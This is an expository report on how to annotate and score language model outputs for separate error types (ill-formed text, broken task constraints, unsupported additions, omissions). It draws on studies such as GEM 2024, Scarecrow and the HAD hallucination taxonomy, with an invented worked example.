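# Scoring language model outputs for separate kinds of error: invalid form, broken task constraints and invented content

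## Three kinds of error and how they overlap

Researchers evaluate a language model's text by giving a sample of outputs to trained annotators, crowd workers or, increasingly, a second language model prompted to act as a judge (an *LLM judge*). In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation and found that 46% of those from 2025 used LLM judges and 43% used human evaluation. Scorers need instructions on what counts as an error, and outputs can contain quite different kinds of error.

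*Validity* is whether an output is well formed by the rules of its language or format, regardless of its content. Grammatical English, code that compiles and a data file that a program can parse are all valid. *Adherence* is whether the output does the task in the prompt and meets the stated constraints. *Added content* is material that the prompt did not supply, support or call for. Many papers call it hallucination, though some use that word for nearly every failure. An *omission* is material that the task required but the output leaves out. The prompt often includes a *source*, which is the facts, table or document to work from, and a statement is *supported* if it follows from that source.

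### One prompt, four faulty replies

The following prompt and the person it describes are both invented: "In one sentence of at most 12 words, say who Mara Lind is, using only: occupation = architect; birthplace = Oslo." Each of the four replies below has something wrong with it and needs a label.

| Reply | The fault | Obvious label |
|---|---|---|
| Mara Lind are an architect born in Oslo. | Wrong verb form | Validity |
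| Mara Lind is an architect. Lind's birthplace is Oslo. | Two sentences | Adherence |
| Mara Lind is an award-winning architect born in Oslo. | No award in the source | Added content |
| Mara Lind is an architect. | No birthplace | Omission |

The ungrammatical reply and the two-sentence reply are easy. Each has one fault and each fault has one name. (The stiff "Lind's" is there on purpose. "She was born in Oslo" would state a gender that the prompt never gave, and a strict annotator could mark the pronoun as added content. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, describe the same bind in translation: when the target language has to mark gender and the English leaves it open, every natural translation may commit to something the source does not contain.)

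"Award-winning" is harder to classify. Nothing in the source supports it, so it is added content. It also breaks the prompt's "using only" constraint, which makes it an adherence error. Both labels are correct, so two annotators who see the same fault can choose different labels and appear to disagree, unless the guidelines specify which label to use.

Whether the missing birthplace is an error depends on how the prompt is read. "Using only" forbids outside facts but doesn't quite say that every listed fact must appear. On the natural reading the prompt requires both, so leaving out Oslo is an omission and therefore a failure of adherence, though on a very literal reading it is not an error. *Towards a Consensus Taxonomy for Annotating Errors in Automatically Generated Text* (Huidrom and Belz, 2023) notes that judging omissions is different in summarisation, where much of the input is supposed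 to be left out.

Validity overlaps with the other two kinds as well. *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework* (2026) tested models on questions about social media posts, sometimes with an instruction to reply only with a percentage in the form "X%". An answer counted as valid if it passed a parsing check and a range check. Yes/no answers passed 93.7–96.7% of the time, depending on the dataset, while the pass rate for percentage answers was as low as 77.3% on one dataset. An answer like "about eighty-five per cent" is good English and is malformed only because the prompt fixed a format, so it is also a failure of adherence.

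Garbled text makes invented content hard to identify, since an annotator who can't tell what a sentence means can't check it against the source. In *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* (2020), three bilingual annotators tagged the unsupported words in machine translations. The authors suspected that consistent agreement was hard to reach partly because ungrammatical translations were difficult to tell from hallucinated ones.

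### One label or several

An annotation scheme can require exactly one label per error or allow several. With single labels, the category counts add up to the number of errors, but annotators need an order of precedence for cases like "award-winning". Allowing several labels removes that need, but one inserted word can then lower an output's score twice, and a high rate of adherence errors may partly reflect insertions that are also counted as added content.

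Van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2021), in *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*, discuss a related problem in sports reports. A generated text gives Player A 2 points, when Player A scored 1 and Player B scored 2, so either the number or the name could be marked as wrong. Annotators tend to classify an error by the shortest correction, but here correcting the number and correcting the name are equally short. The paper lists four options, which are to split the credit between the categories, apply both labels, count ambiguous cases separately, or fix an order of preference in advance, as Thomson and Reiter did in 2020 (name first, then number, word and context).

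The Lind case differs from the sports report, where the annotator can't tell which of two errors occurred. In the Lind case both errors occurred, and the only sensible repair is to delete "award-winning". Picking one label by a fixed order is reasonable when the annotator can't tell which error occurred, but when both did, it discards a correct label.

Huidrom and Belz also define errors by their repair. After comparing 15 annotation schemes, they found near-complete agreement at the top level: an omission is fixed by adding something, an addition by removing something, and a substitution by replacing something. "Mara Lind is a lawyer born in Oslo" contains one substitution, "lawyer" for "architect", and under their definition annotators can't also count it as an omission and an addition. Without the substitution category, annotators would count the same slip twice, with "lawyer" as an addition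 and "architect" as an omission. Huidrom and Belz had not yet tried the scheme out with annotators when they published it.

Rules about which error takes precedence sometimes appear only in the details of the annotation instructions. In *HalluVerse25* (2025), a multilingual dataset of sentences edited to contain false content, annotators chose a single label for each sentence pair. They were to enter 0 if the edited sentence contained no hallucination or if it contained ungrammatical content. A sentence with both a grammar mistake and an invented fact therefore gets the same label as one with neither. This may be sensible for removing bad test items, but it would be a poor way to count errors.

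Labeling individual stretches of text helps separate errors that occur in different places. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic question-answering outputs, uses this method because one answer may contain, for example, both a wrong entity and a fabricated source. Scorers still need a rule for cases where two errors involve the same word.

### Two meanings of "unfaithful"

Much of the literature calls outputs "faithful" when they stick to what the prompt supplied, and the word has two senses that are easy to confuse.

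In the narrow sense, an output is unfaithful if it says something the source does not support. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses this definition and treats constraints on style, attributes or content separately, as "controllability". *FEQA* (2020), on summarisation, uses the same test in its instructions to crowd workers, who were to select "unfaithful" if the source does not express the information in the sentence.

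Faithfulness in the broad sense includes following the task's instructions. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) use this sense in *HAD*. Under "faithfulness hallucination", their taxonomy has separate categories for broken requirements such as length or format, baseless information and omitted information. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) also counts an output as unfaithful if it leaves out critical elements.

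The unfaithfulness rate for the four Lind replies is 25% under Li and colleagues' definition and 75% under Xu and colleagues' definition. Under the first, only the reply with "award-winning" is unfaithful. Under the second, every reply is unfaithful except the ungrammatical one, which doesn't count because none of the eleven categories is plainly about grammar.

*OpeNLGauge* (2025), which describes an automatic evaluation method, defines two measures that distinguish adding facts from omitting them. Faithfulness is equivalent to precision, the share of what the text says that the data support. Coverage is analogous to recall, the share of the data that appears in the text. The "award-winning" reply states three facts about Lind, two of them supported, so its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 2/2. The reply without Oslo has precision 1/1 and recall 1/2. The two-sentence reply correctly scores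 1 on both, since its fault is not factual.

From here on, this report uses "supported" and "unsupported" in the narrow sense and classes broken instructions and omissions under adherence. It uses "faithful" and "unfaithful" only where an author's own usage matters. Belikova and Rykov (2026) stress in *Mycelium* that support from the source is separate from truth in the world. For example, a real Mara Lind might well have won awards that the source doesn't mention.

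### Scales, spans and agreement

Annotators record their judgements in a few standard forms. They can rate each output on a scale, typically from 1 to 5, for each *criterion* (a question about the output that gets its own score). They can use yes/no labels to record only whether an error is present. They can also mark an *error span*, the stretch of words that contains the error, and label it.

Annotators disagree in different ways depending on the form of annotation. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition in hallucination detection, used yes/no labels from five annotators per item, and the annotators were split on 29–32% of the items. When annotators mark spans, they may agree that something is wrong but differ over where it starts, with one marking "award-winning" and another "an award-winning architect". Belikova and Rykov compared pairs of differing annotations on one English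 test set and found that 22.3% had the same number of separate spans and nested marked regions.

The share of items on which two annotators agree is a flattering number, because some agreement comes free. If each of them calls 5% of outputs ungrammatical entirely at random, they will still agree about 90.5% of the time, mostly on outputs that both passed. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

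Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. *FormalRx* (2026), which classifies errors in formalised mathematics, reports 94.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.895 for one of its labelling tasks. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half the items. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure for more than two annotators and for ordered scales, and AC1 is less sensitive to how rare a label is. Van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend calculating agreement for each error type as well as overall. The separate figures matter here because overall agreement can be high even when annotators apply one category inconsistently.

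### From adequacy and fluency to invented content

The practice of scoring form and content separately comes from machine translation. ALPAC's *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966) describes a trial in which John B. Carroll had 36 raters judge human and machine translations from Russian on two scales, intelligibility and fidelity. Raters judged intelligibility without reference to the original. For fidelity, they first read the translation and then rated how much information the original added, so a high score meant a bad translation. Carroll thought the two properties were conceptually independent, but their average scores were very highly correlated.

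On the fidelity scale, where lower ratings were better, a 1 meant that the reader learned nothing new from the original. A 0 meant that the translator had added meaning, apparently to make the passage easier to understand. A translation with that kind of addition therefore scored better than one that conveyed the original perfectly.

The modern terms *adequacy*, for content, and *fluency*, for form, became established in evaluations run for the US defence research agency DARPA. White, O'Connell and Carlson (1993), in *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, wanted a cheaper method than a panel of professional translators, who took 26 minutes per passage. English speakers who didn't know the source language took 11 minutes to rate adequacy and four to rate fluency on a five-point scale. Their five-point ratings also separated good systems from bad ones better than the panel's had. A three-point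 scale worked slightly better than the five-point one for fluency but much worse for adequacy.

*The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) sets out the procedure that became standard in the programme. For adequacy, an evaluator judged how much of the information in each fragment of a professional translation appeared in the machine's version. For fluency, the evaluator judged each sentence as English, without a correct version to compare it with. The procedure converted each judgement $j$, from 1 to 5, to $(j-1)/4$ and averaged the results over the passage.

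Adequacy in this form measures recall, meaning how much of the reference appears in the output. If the professional translation reads "Mara Lind is an architect born in Oslo" and the machine translation adds "award-winning", the machine translation still gets perfect scores for adequacy and fluency, because it is fluent and contains every fragment of the reference. Later users of the scales also checked the output for the reference's content. In *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), annotators rated how much of the reference's meaning the translation conveyed, from "none" to "all". Gain and colleagues, by contrast, list unsupported information among the failures of adequacy.

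The gap probably mattered little while machine translations were visibly bad. Then neural networks began to write good sentences with the wrong content. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained systems on one kind of text and tested them on another. Given the German for "Look around you", a neural system trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls." An older statistical system, trained on medical texts, produced "Schaue by dich around." A reader who knows no German can see that the second output is useless but has no way to tell that the first is wrong.

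Summarisation had the same problem. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reports hallucinations in more than 70% of single-sentence summaries, either *intrinsic* (the summary misuses information from the document) or *extrinsic* (it adds information that a reader could not infer from the document). Fluency became less informative as nearly all outputs became fluent, and Yang and colleagues found that researchers in dialogue generation now use it as a criterion much less than they did. Some evaluations still include it. For *COILD* (2026), on translation between Indian languages, two native speakers rated each output from 1 to 5 for adequacy and fluency.

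Neither scale measures whether an output meets a constraint such as "at most 12 words". A translation system has one known task, but a general-purpose language model gets a new task with every prompt, so adherence to the task becomes something to measure separately.

Evaluators disagree about how to use these criteria. Some score each one separately. They would give the "award-winning" reply full marks for validity but mark it down for added content, and perhaps for adherence too. Others would class both that reply and the two-sentence reply as hallucinations. A third approach is to give the whole reply one score, or simply choose between it and another reply. A fourth is to write a *rubric*, a list of requirements for the prompt: one sentence, no more than 12 words, both facts, nothing else. The "award-winning" reply meets all but the last.

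## The case for scoring each kind of error separately

Developers who score each kind of error separately mostly want to know what to repair. A low overall rating shows that an output is bad, but not whether the system needs to improve its grammar, include more of the source or invent less. Huidrom and Belz give this as a reason for error analysis, which shows how often each weakness occurs, while a global quality score doesn't. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, raise a similar objection to the usual alternatives. A side-by-side comparison can only show which of two systems is better, and a rating on a scale doesn't explain why a text received it or which part is at fault.

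Behind this is a claim about the errors themselves, namely that they have different causes, do different harm and need different repairs.

There is fairly good evidence that different kinds of error have different causes. A language model writes by repeatedly picking the next word from a pool of likely candidates, and a developer can set the width of the pool. Dou and colleagues varied this setting in GPT-3 and had crowd workers mark the errors. A wider pool led to less repetition but more text that strayed from the prompt. Total marked error fell, so a developer who tracked only the total would have widened the pool without learning that the text strayed more. Errors with different causes also need different fixes. Penalizing words the model has already used is an obvious remedy for repetition, but it will not fix a missing birthplace.

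In *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems*, Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi (2024) studied programs that turn *triples* into sentences. A triple is a fact in three parts, such as Mara Lind | birthplace | Oslo. When the input contained kinds of fact that were absent from the training data, omissions rose from 0.14 to 0.30 per triple, while additions rose only from 0.20 to 0.25. Systems with nearly the same total could also make different kinds of error. On 30 outputs each, GPT-3.5 made 39 errors (26 additions and 13 omissions), and an older neural system, cuni-ufal, made 40 (15 additions, 21 omissions and 4 repetitions).

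The claim about harm rests more on reasoning than on measurement. A reader who sees "Mara Lind are an architect" will notice the slip and still understand the sentence. But a reader can't tell from "Mara Lind is an architect" that a birthplace is missing, and "award-winning" looks as reliable as the rest of its sentence. Dou and colleagues had workers grade each error's severity from 1 to 3, but the grades measure how hard the text is to understand, so a fluent invention could get a 1 and still be the most damaging error in the paragraph.

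### Setting up the annotation

Each criterion needs a definition that annotators can apply on their own. *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition between data-to-text systems. The competition defined No-Additions as "ONLY information from the table is present in the text" and No-Omissions as all the information in the table being present. Some of the inputs were deliberately false, so the instructions added that both criteria concern the source, not truth.

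Scoring guidelines also need to settle borderline cases. The guidelines from Huidrom and colleagues allow "plays for" when the source gives a footballer's youth club, since that follows from the source, and they allow 1234 m to become 1.234 km. They count changing "AC Hotel Bella Sky Copenhagen" to "hotel bella sky copenhagen" as an error.

The evaluator then decides what the annotators see. Huidrom and Belz define an error of content as a difference between the information in the output and the information in the input, so annotators need the source to find one. Errors of form are flaws in the wording itself, which annotators can judge from the output alone. Fluency raters in the ARPA translation trials had to judge this way because they had no correct version to look at. GEM raters only received an instruction that they didn't need to consider the source for grammar and fluency, which is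 a weaker safeguard. Hiding who wrote the text can also help. Dou and colleagues mixed human-written paragraphs with machine-written ones and didn't tell the workers which was which.

Annotators can rate the whole text or mark error spans. Dou and colleagues asked for the smallest span that contains the problem, because an analyst can widen a span later but can't narrow it. Omissions are awkward to mark because the output has no words to highlight. Huidrom and Belz suggest marking an empty span roughly where the missing content belongs and linking it to the corresponding words in the source. In the 2024 study, annotators marked the omitted words in the source.

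Error spans can be measured by their number or by how much text they cover, and the choice can change the findings. GPT-3 repeated itself in about as many places as the smaller GPT-2 models did, but its repetitions covered more of the text. It tended to rephrase whole ideas, while the smaller models repeated words and short phrases.

A fixed order of questions makes annotators look for each kind of error deliberately. Huidrom and colleagues had annotators check that each element of the source appeared in the text, then check each phrase of the text against the source, and then look for repetition. The evaluator also needs a rule for phrases with more than one fault. Dou and colleagues allowed one label per span but let spans overlap, so a phrase with two faults gets two spans. Whole-text ratings usually have no such rule.

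Training raters can be expensive. Dou and colleagues paid each crowd worker $40 to take a combined course and test, and kept those who scored at least 90 out of 100. Even these workers missed many errors, although most of what they marked was a real problem, so ten of them annotated every paragraph. GEM, which also recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, had raters score a common set of 80 English outputs and gave no further work to anyone whose average kappa fell below 0.5. Filtering raters this way raises agreement more or less by construction, and Sedoc and colleagues point out that raters who agree can still be wrong.

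The last step is to calculate agreement for each criterion. In GEM, Krippendorff's alpha for the English ratings was 0.64 for No-Omissions, 0.67 for No-Additions, 0.47 for Grammaticality and 0.43 for Fluency. The Spanish raters agreed more on every criterion (0.84, 0.85, 0.72 and 0.72, in the same order). In both languages, raters agreed more about which facts were in the text than about how well it was written.

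Alpha can overstate agreement between annotators when an error is rare. Dou and colleagues report an alpha of 0.98 for statements that the annotator knew to be false, but of the words that at least one annotator marked this way, only 12% were also marked by a second. The high alpha comes from the many words that nobody marked. For text that strayed from the prompt, alpha was only 0.71, but 61% of the marked words had a mark from a second annotator.

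### Three designs

Huidrom and Belz's consensus taxonomy, the GEM criteria, and Dou and colleagues' Scarecrow scheme all distinguish kinds of error, but they set different boundaries between them. The table shows how each would probably treat the four Lind replies and the reply that describes Lind as a lawyer.

| Fault | Consensus taxonomy | Scarecrow | GEM criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lind are" | Outside its scope | Grammar and Usage | Lower Grammaticality |
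| Two sentences instead of one | Outside its scope | No clear label | No clear criterion |
| "Award-winning" | Addition | Needs Google | Lower No-Additions |
| No birthplace | Omission | Nothing to mark | Lower No-Omissions |
| "Lawyer" for "architect" | Substitution | Off-Prompt | Lower No-Omissions and No-Additions |

None of the three has a criterion for whether an output obeys a constraint such as "one sentence of at most 12 words", so the two-sentence reply doesn't properly fit in any of them. The consensus taxonomy draws on schemes for translation, summarisation and data-to-text systems, Scarecrow was made for news articles that a model continues, and the GEM criteria are for putting facts into words. Using them on a general-purpose model requires adding a criterion for adherence to constraints.

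The consensus taxonomy covers only content errors. It divides them into omission, addition and substitution, with finer types such as duplication (a kind of addition) and wrong order (a kind of substitution). Annotators can also label any error by whether it changes a name, a number, a negation or the sentiment, how severe it is, how many words it involves, and whether those words carry much meaning. Huidrom and Belz keep these labels outside the main tree because otherwise every branch would need its own "wrong number" category.

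A year later, Huidrom and colleagues used a reduced version with only omission, addition and repetition. Fifteen annotators marked 450 outputs from 15 systems. Without a substitution category, the shortened hotel name counts as one omission and one addition, which is the double counting that the original definitions rule out.

This affects one of the study's main findings, that systems with more omissions also made more additions (a correlation of 0.715). The paper suggests a common cause, such as neural systems adding content to compensate for what they leave out. But some of the correlation may come from wrong renderings that count as both an omission and an addition. The correlation also depends heavily on two weak systems, NILC and Huawei Noah's Ark Lab. The published counts for the other 13 systems give a correlation of only about 0.36. Each output had only one annotator, so the study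 couldn't measure agreement between annotators.

Scarecrow is now mainly of historical interest because the models it covers are so old, but it remains one of the most thorough attempts at separate labels. It divides errors into ten types, grouped as language errors (grammar, repetition, straying from the prompt, self-contradiction, incoherence), factual errors (bad arithmetic, known falsehoods, violations of common sense) and "reader issues" (jargon and claims that a reader would have to look up). Crowd workers marked over 41,000 spans in about 1,300 paragraphs, each continuing a news article from its opening sentence.

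Continuing an article requires invention, so Scarecrow doesn't treat added content as an error in itself. Workers used the "Needs Google" label only to mark claims that needed checking, and were told not to check them. They applied it most often to human-written news, as one would expect of text full of names and dates.

The separate labels revealed patterns that an overall score would have hidden. Larger models produced fewer known falsehoods and less incoherence, but arithmetic errors stopped declining before GPT-3. However, a low count for one error can be a side effect of a high count for another. GPT-2 Small, the weakest model, contradicted itself less than most of the others. Dou and colleagues think this was because so little of its text made sense that it rarely made a clear statement to contradict.

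False error marks are a bigger problem. At its best setting, GPT-3 got about as few marks as the human-written articles. One of the researchers then checked 160 of the marks and estimated that 48% of those on GPT-3's text were genuine, compared with 9% of those on human text, so the similar totals were mostly due to false marks. Current models write far better than GPT-3 did, so an evaluator who reuses the scheme today can expect many of the marks to be wrong.

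**The GEM criteria** require less work from annotators, who give each text four ratings from 1 to 7 without marking or explaining anything. Grammaticality covers grammar and spelling, and Fluency covers whether the text flows well and reads naturally.

### The GEM results

The systems in the competition received between two and seven triples and had to express them as text. Three of the six datasets came from the same source as an earlier competition, WebNLG, and the other three from newly collected Wikidata facts. Each group of three had a factual version, a counterfactual version with swapped names (Lady Gaga, born in 1961) and a fictional version (Wonyer Lator, born in 4397). The organisers evaluated 180 inputs from each dataset and collected 62,756 English ratings, or 15,689 for each criterion, with at least two raters per text.

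Four LLM judges (o3-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a version of DeepSeek-R1) also scored every output. All four are well behind today's models. Their prompt contained the same information that the human raters had, and required a short justification and a score on each criterion in one reply.

The table gives the mean human rating over all English datasets, with the mean of the LLM judges in brackets.

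| System | Method | No-Omissions | No-Additions | Grammaticality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | Rules + Mixtral | 5.89 (6.85) | 5.66 (6.80) | 6.04 (6.97) | 5.98 (6.95) |
| DipInfo-UniTo | Rules + Mistral | 5.58 (6.57) | 5.60 (6.83) | 5.85 (6.92) | 5.78 (6.87) |
| RDFpyrealb | Rules only | 5.57 (6.78) | 5.24 (6.73) | 4.44 (5.88) | 4.60 (5.85) |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | Fine-tuned Mistral | 5.43 (6.56) | 5.31 (6.74) | 5.79 (6.95) | 5.75 (6.93) |
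| OSU-CompLing | Fine-tuned Llama 2 | 4.73 (6.19) | 4.56 (6.60) | 5.15 (6.75) | 5.23 (6.82) |
| DCU-NLG-Small | Rules + small T5 | 4.47 (5.46) | 4.31 (5.92) | 5.09 (6.75) | 5.07 (6.61) |

The scores for RDFpyrealb, which generates text entirely by rule, are the best evidence in the table for scoring errors separately. On No-Omissions it scores 5.57, which puts it in the second cluster with DipInfo-UniTo (systems share a cluster when the difference between them is not statistically significant). On Grammaticality it is last by a wide margin, at 4.44. OSU-CompLing has roughly the opposite profile, with better prose and worse accuracy. The plain average of the four human scores is 4.96 for RDFpyrealb and 4.92 for OSU-CompLing. An evaluator who saw only these averages would call the systems equivalent, even though they would suit quite different users.

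DCU-NLG-Small also starts from hand-written rules. According to *DCU-NLG-Small at the GEM'24 Data-to-Text Task* (Mille, Sabry and Belz, 2024), the rules produce semantically correct English, which a small language model then paraphrases to make it more fluent. The system scored 0.65 higher than RDFpyrealb on Grammaticality and 0.47 higher on Fluency, but 1.10 lower on No-Omissions and 0.93 lower on No-Additions. Sedoc and colleagues conclude that improving the form made the text less accurate. That is the most likely explanation, but the two systems use different rules, and GEM didn't score DCU-NLG-Small's text before paraphrasing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that step.

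A seventh system, DCU-ADAPT-modPB, entered only the WebNLG half. There it had the highest human scores for No-Additions (5.62), Grammaticality (6.21) and Fluency (6.12), but came fifth of seven on No-Omissions (5.33). Huidrom, Osuji and colleagues (2025) investigated the omissions in *DCU-ADAPT-modPB at the GEM’24 Data-to-Text Task*. Their system uses Flan-T5 to put the facts in order before larger models write the sentences. When the team inspected the intermediate outputs, they found that Flan-T5 sometimes dropped facts while ordering them. They didn't count how often, but they now knew which component to look at. On a plain average of the four criteria, the system would have come first in that half of the competition, at 5.82 to SaarLST's 5.78, so the team would have had no reason to look for the problem if they had seen only the average.

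The systems' strengths also differed by dataset. On the unfamiliar Wikidata facts, RDFpyrealb's No-Additions score fell from 5.47 to 5.00 and its Grammaticality score from 4.69 to 4.18. The systems built mainly on language models mostly scored about the same as before, and SaarLST improved. The pattern reversed when the names were swapped. RDFpyrealb scored almost the same on the factual and counterfactual versions, while SaarLST's No-Additions score fell from 5.88 to 5.33.

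For Spanish, GEM had only three systems and 27,936 ratings. OSU-CompLing and DCU-NLG-PBN shared the top cluster on three of the four criteria but fell into separate clusters on No-Omissions (6.07 against 5.87). DCU-NLG-Small came last on all four.

The LLM judges ranked the English systems much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.89 or 0.94 for each criterion. Their actual scores are less useful because they very often gave the maximum of 7 and produced more ties. The mean score for Grammaticality was 6.97, which leaves almost no room to distinguish a good system from a better one.

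Conventional automatic metrics give each text a single number, and in GEM that number mostly reflected form. BLEU, which counts the word sequences that an output shares with a reference text, correlated more closely with human scores for grammar and fluency than with those for accuracy. BERTScore correlated positively with the form scores but not with the accuracy scores, even though it compares meanings rather than exact words and so should do better on accuracy. These correlations are rough because they cover only six systems, but they support the worry that a single number can hide errors in content.

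### Awkward wording and low accuracy scores

The GEM scores are also evidence against treating the four criteria as separate measurements, since the criteria behave more like two, one for accuracy and one for form. Human raters ranked the six English systems in the same order for Grammaticality as for Fluency, and in nearly the same order for No-Omissions as for No-Additions (a correlation of 0.94). For individual Spanish texts, the correlation between Grammaticality and Fluency was 0.97, so asking raters about both added very little.

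Even those two are not very distinct. In the Spanish ratings, accuracy and form correlated at around 0.7. In the English table, the human raters put the five systems other than RDFpyrealb in exactly the same order on all four criteria, so any one criterion would have been enough to rank those five.

One explanation is that better systems are better at everything. Another is that raters let a general impression of the text affect every score, which psychologists call a *halo effect*. Sedoc and colleagues think the quality of the writing probably influenced the human accuracy scores. They point out that the LLM judges ranked RDFpyrealb higher for accuracy than people did, placing it in the top cluster for No-Omissions. People and LLMs both gave low marks for form to a set of human-written WebNLG texts, but the human raters also placed these texts near the bottom for No-Omissions, while the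 LLM judges placed them in the top cluster. The LLM judges' accuracy scores were also less closely correlated with form, and some of the correlations were negative.

This is suggestive, but it assumes that the LLM judges are more accurate than the human raters, and GEM has no independent count of missing facts to confirm that. There is also evidence against a halo effect. Huidrom and colleagues reproduce the human scores from WebNLG 2020, where the two template-based systems were rated highest of the 13 systems for covering the data but among the lowest for fluency. Those raters evidently could credit a stilted text for being complete. In GEM, RDFpyrealb also beat OSU-CompLing by 0.84 on No-Omissions while trailing it by 0.71 on Grammaticality, so any halo was too weak to hide a large difference.

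If the organisers are right, the main example still supports separate scores, but the case for them is weaker in everyday use. RDFpyrealb's 5.57 would be an underestimate, and the gap between its accuracy and its grammar would be wider than the table shows. But developers also want to act on small differences, which become hard to interpret. A team that scores 5.4 on No-Omissions against a rival's 5.6 can't tell whether its system left out more facts or just wrote clumsier sentences, and it might raise the score by polishing the prose. Correlations aren't enough to determine the size of this effect, which requires experiments that change the wording but keep the facts the same. In the meantime, marking spans may help, because an annotator who has to point to the missing triple is less able to rely on a general impression than one who gives a mark out of seven.

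## The case for treating them all as hallucination

A single broad category avoids some of the disagreements that separate labels cause. Annotators can disagree over whether "award-winning" is added content or a breach of the "using only" constraint, but if both count as hallucination, they will at least agree that the reply contains one.

The main argument is that users have much the same complaint whether they ask for Spanish explorers and get a Portuguese one or ask for a biography and get an invented prize. In both cases, the reply is fluent and plausible but departs from what the user asked for or supplied, and the user may rely on it. A company that screens replies before users see them also needs to know whether to hold a reply back before it needs to know what kind of error the reply contains. So it makes sense to treat these errors as one family with subtypes, and to use one detector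 for all of them.

This argument is less convincing for errors that users can see. Anyone can count the sentences in the two-sentence reply about Mara Lind, so its length may annoy users but won't mislead them. There is also little direct evidence on how users group errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites an audit of 103 papers and a survey of 171 practitioners, which found a gap between how researchers define hallucination and how users experience it. That gap doesn't show that users would prefer one broad category.

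### Factuality and faithfulness

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the usual taxonomy of hallucinations. Its abstract describes hallucination as plausible but nonfactual content, but the taxonomy is broader. *Factuality hallucination* contradicts a known real-world fact or makes one up. *Faithfulness hallucination* conflicts with the user's instructions, the context in the prompt, or the rest of the output.

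An output can be unfaithful to its prompt, false, or both. If a real Mara Lind was born in Bergen, for instance, "an architect born in Oslo" would be faithful to the prompt but false.

The older division into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination is based only on comparing an output with its source, so it has no obvious place for a reply that ignores a length limit. Huang and colleagues' category of "instruction inconsistency", a subtype of faithfulness hallucination, covers such replies. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also treats conflict with instructions as a subtype of faithfulness hallucination.

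Xu and colleagues split the two branches into 11 categories. The table lists each category with its number of examples in their test set and their main detector's F1 score. F1 combines precision (how often the detector is right when it uses a label) with recall (the share of real cases it labels correctly), and a perfect score is 100. The bottom four rows are factuality hallucinations and the rest are faithfulness hallucinations.

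| Category | What goes wrong | Test items | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task type inconsistency | Does a different task | 40 | 63.1 |
| Task requirement inconsistency | Breaks a requirement such as length, format or tone | 102 | 47.1 |
| Contradiction with input content | Conflicts with the prompt | 150 | 71.4 |
| Baseless information | Adds unsupported material where the task rules it out | 127 | 84.8 |
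| Information omission | Leaves out something the task needs | 95 | 70.7 |
| Contradiction within output | Contradicts itself or reasons badly | 152 | 74.5 |
| Structural incoherence | Is repetitive, disjointed or unfinished | 197 | 89.7 |
| Factual recall error | Gets a single fact wrong | 66 | 35.9 |
| Factual inference error | Confuses or misconnects several facts | 54 | 26.9 |
| Fabricated entity | Invents a person, thing or concept | 74 | 81.5 |
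| Fictional attribution | Invents a claim about something real | 67 | 70.5 |

In this report's terms, doing the wrong task, breaking a requirement and omitting information are failures of adherence, while baseless information is added content. Structural incoherence is closest to a validity error because it includes unfinished text and badly joined clauses, but it mostly concerns organisation.

One of the paper's prompts, which asks for corrections to "The dog barked loudley at it's foe," illustrates two of the categories well. A reply that adds a squirrel on a nearby branch contains baseless information, and "The dog barked loudly" omits the foe. Other examples are less clear. Xu and colleagues' example of contradiction with input content is a reply that describes "Imposters Syndrome" when the question was about "Imposter Syndrome". The only visible fault is the extra "s", which most people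 would call a spelling mistake.

### One detector for eleven categories

To create training data, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert errors into correct outputs from about ten kinds of task, choosing error categories to suit each task (new material is acceptable in a story but not in a paraphrase). Each prompt named one category, included three examples and specified a single faulty stretch of text with no other changes. GPT-4o then checked the results, and about 90,000 errors passed. The final training set had 90,172 items, roughly a third of them correct outputs.

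For the test set, two of the researchers independently checked each sample against the definition of its category. About a third of the samples failed, and the researchers rewrote those where they could. They ended up with 1,124 faulty outputs and added the same number of correct ones.

Their main detector, HAD-14B, is a fine-tuned version of the open model Qwen2.5-14B. It names the category, marks the faulty span and writes a correction. On the test set, it had 89.1% accuracy at telling faulty outputs from correct ones and 83.05% at naming the category, with "no hallucination" counting as a category. GPT-4o, working only from written descriptions and two examples, scored 63.08% and 40.30%. The comparison favors HAD-14B because it was trained on errors made in the same way as those in the test set.

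The paper's results for individual categories don't match these headline figures. The category results imply 86.6% accuracy on the yes/no question and 76.2% on the category. They also imply that HAD-14B caught 976 of the 1,124 faulty outputs and put 744 of those in the right category, so it mislabeled about a quarter of the errors it caught.

Broken requirements were among the hardest to label. HAD-14B correctly labelled only 44% of them, and about half of the broken requirements it flagged were real. It often labelled factual errors as correct text, and it confused contradictions of the prompt with contradictions inside the output.

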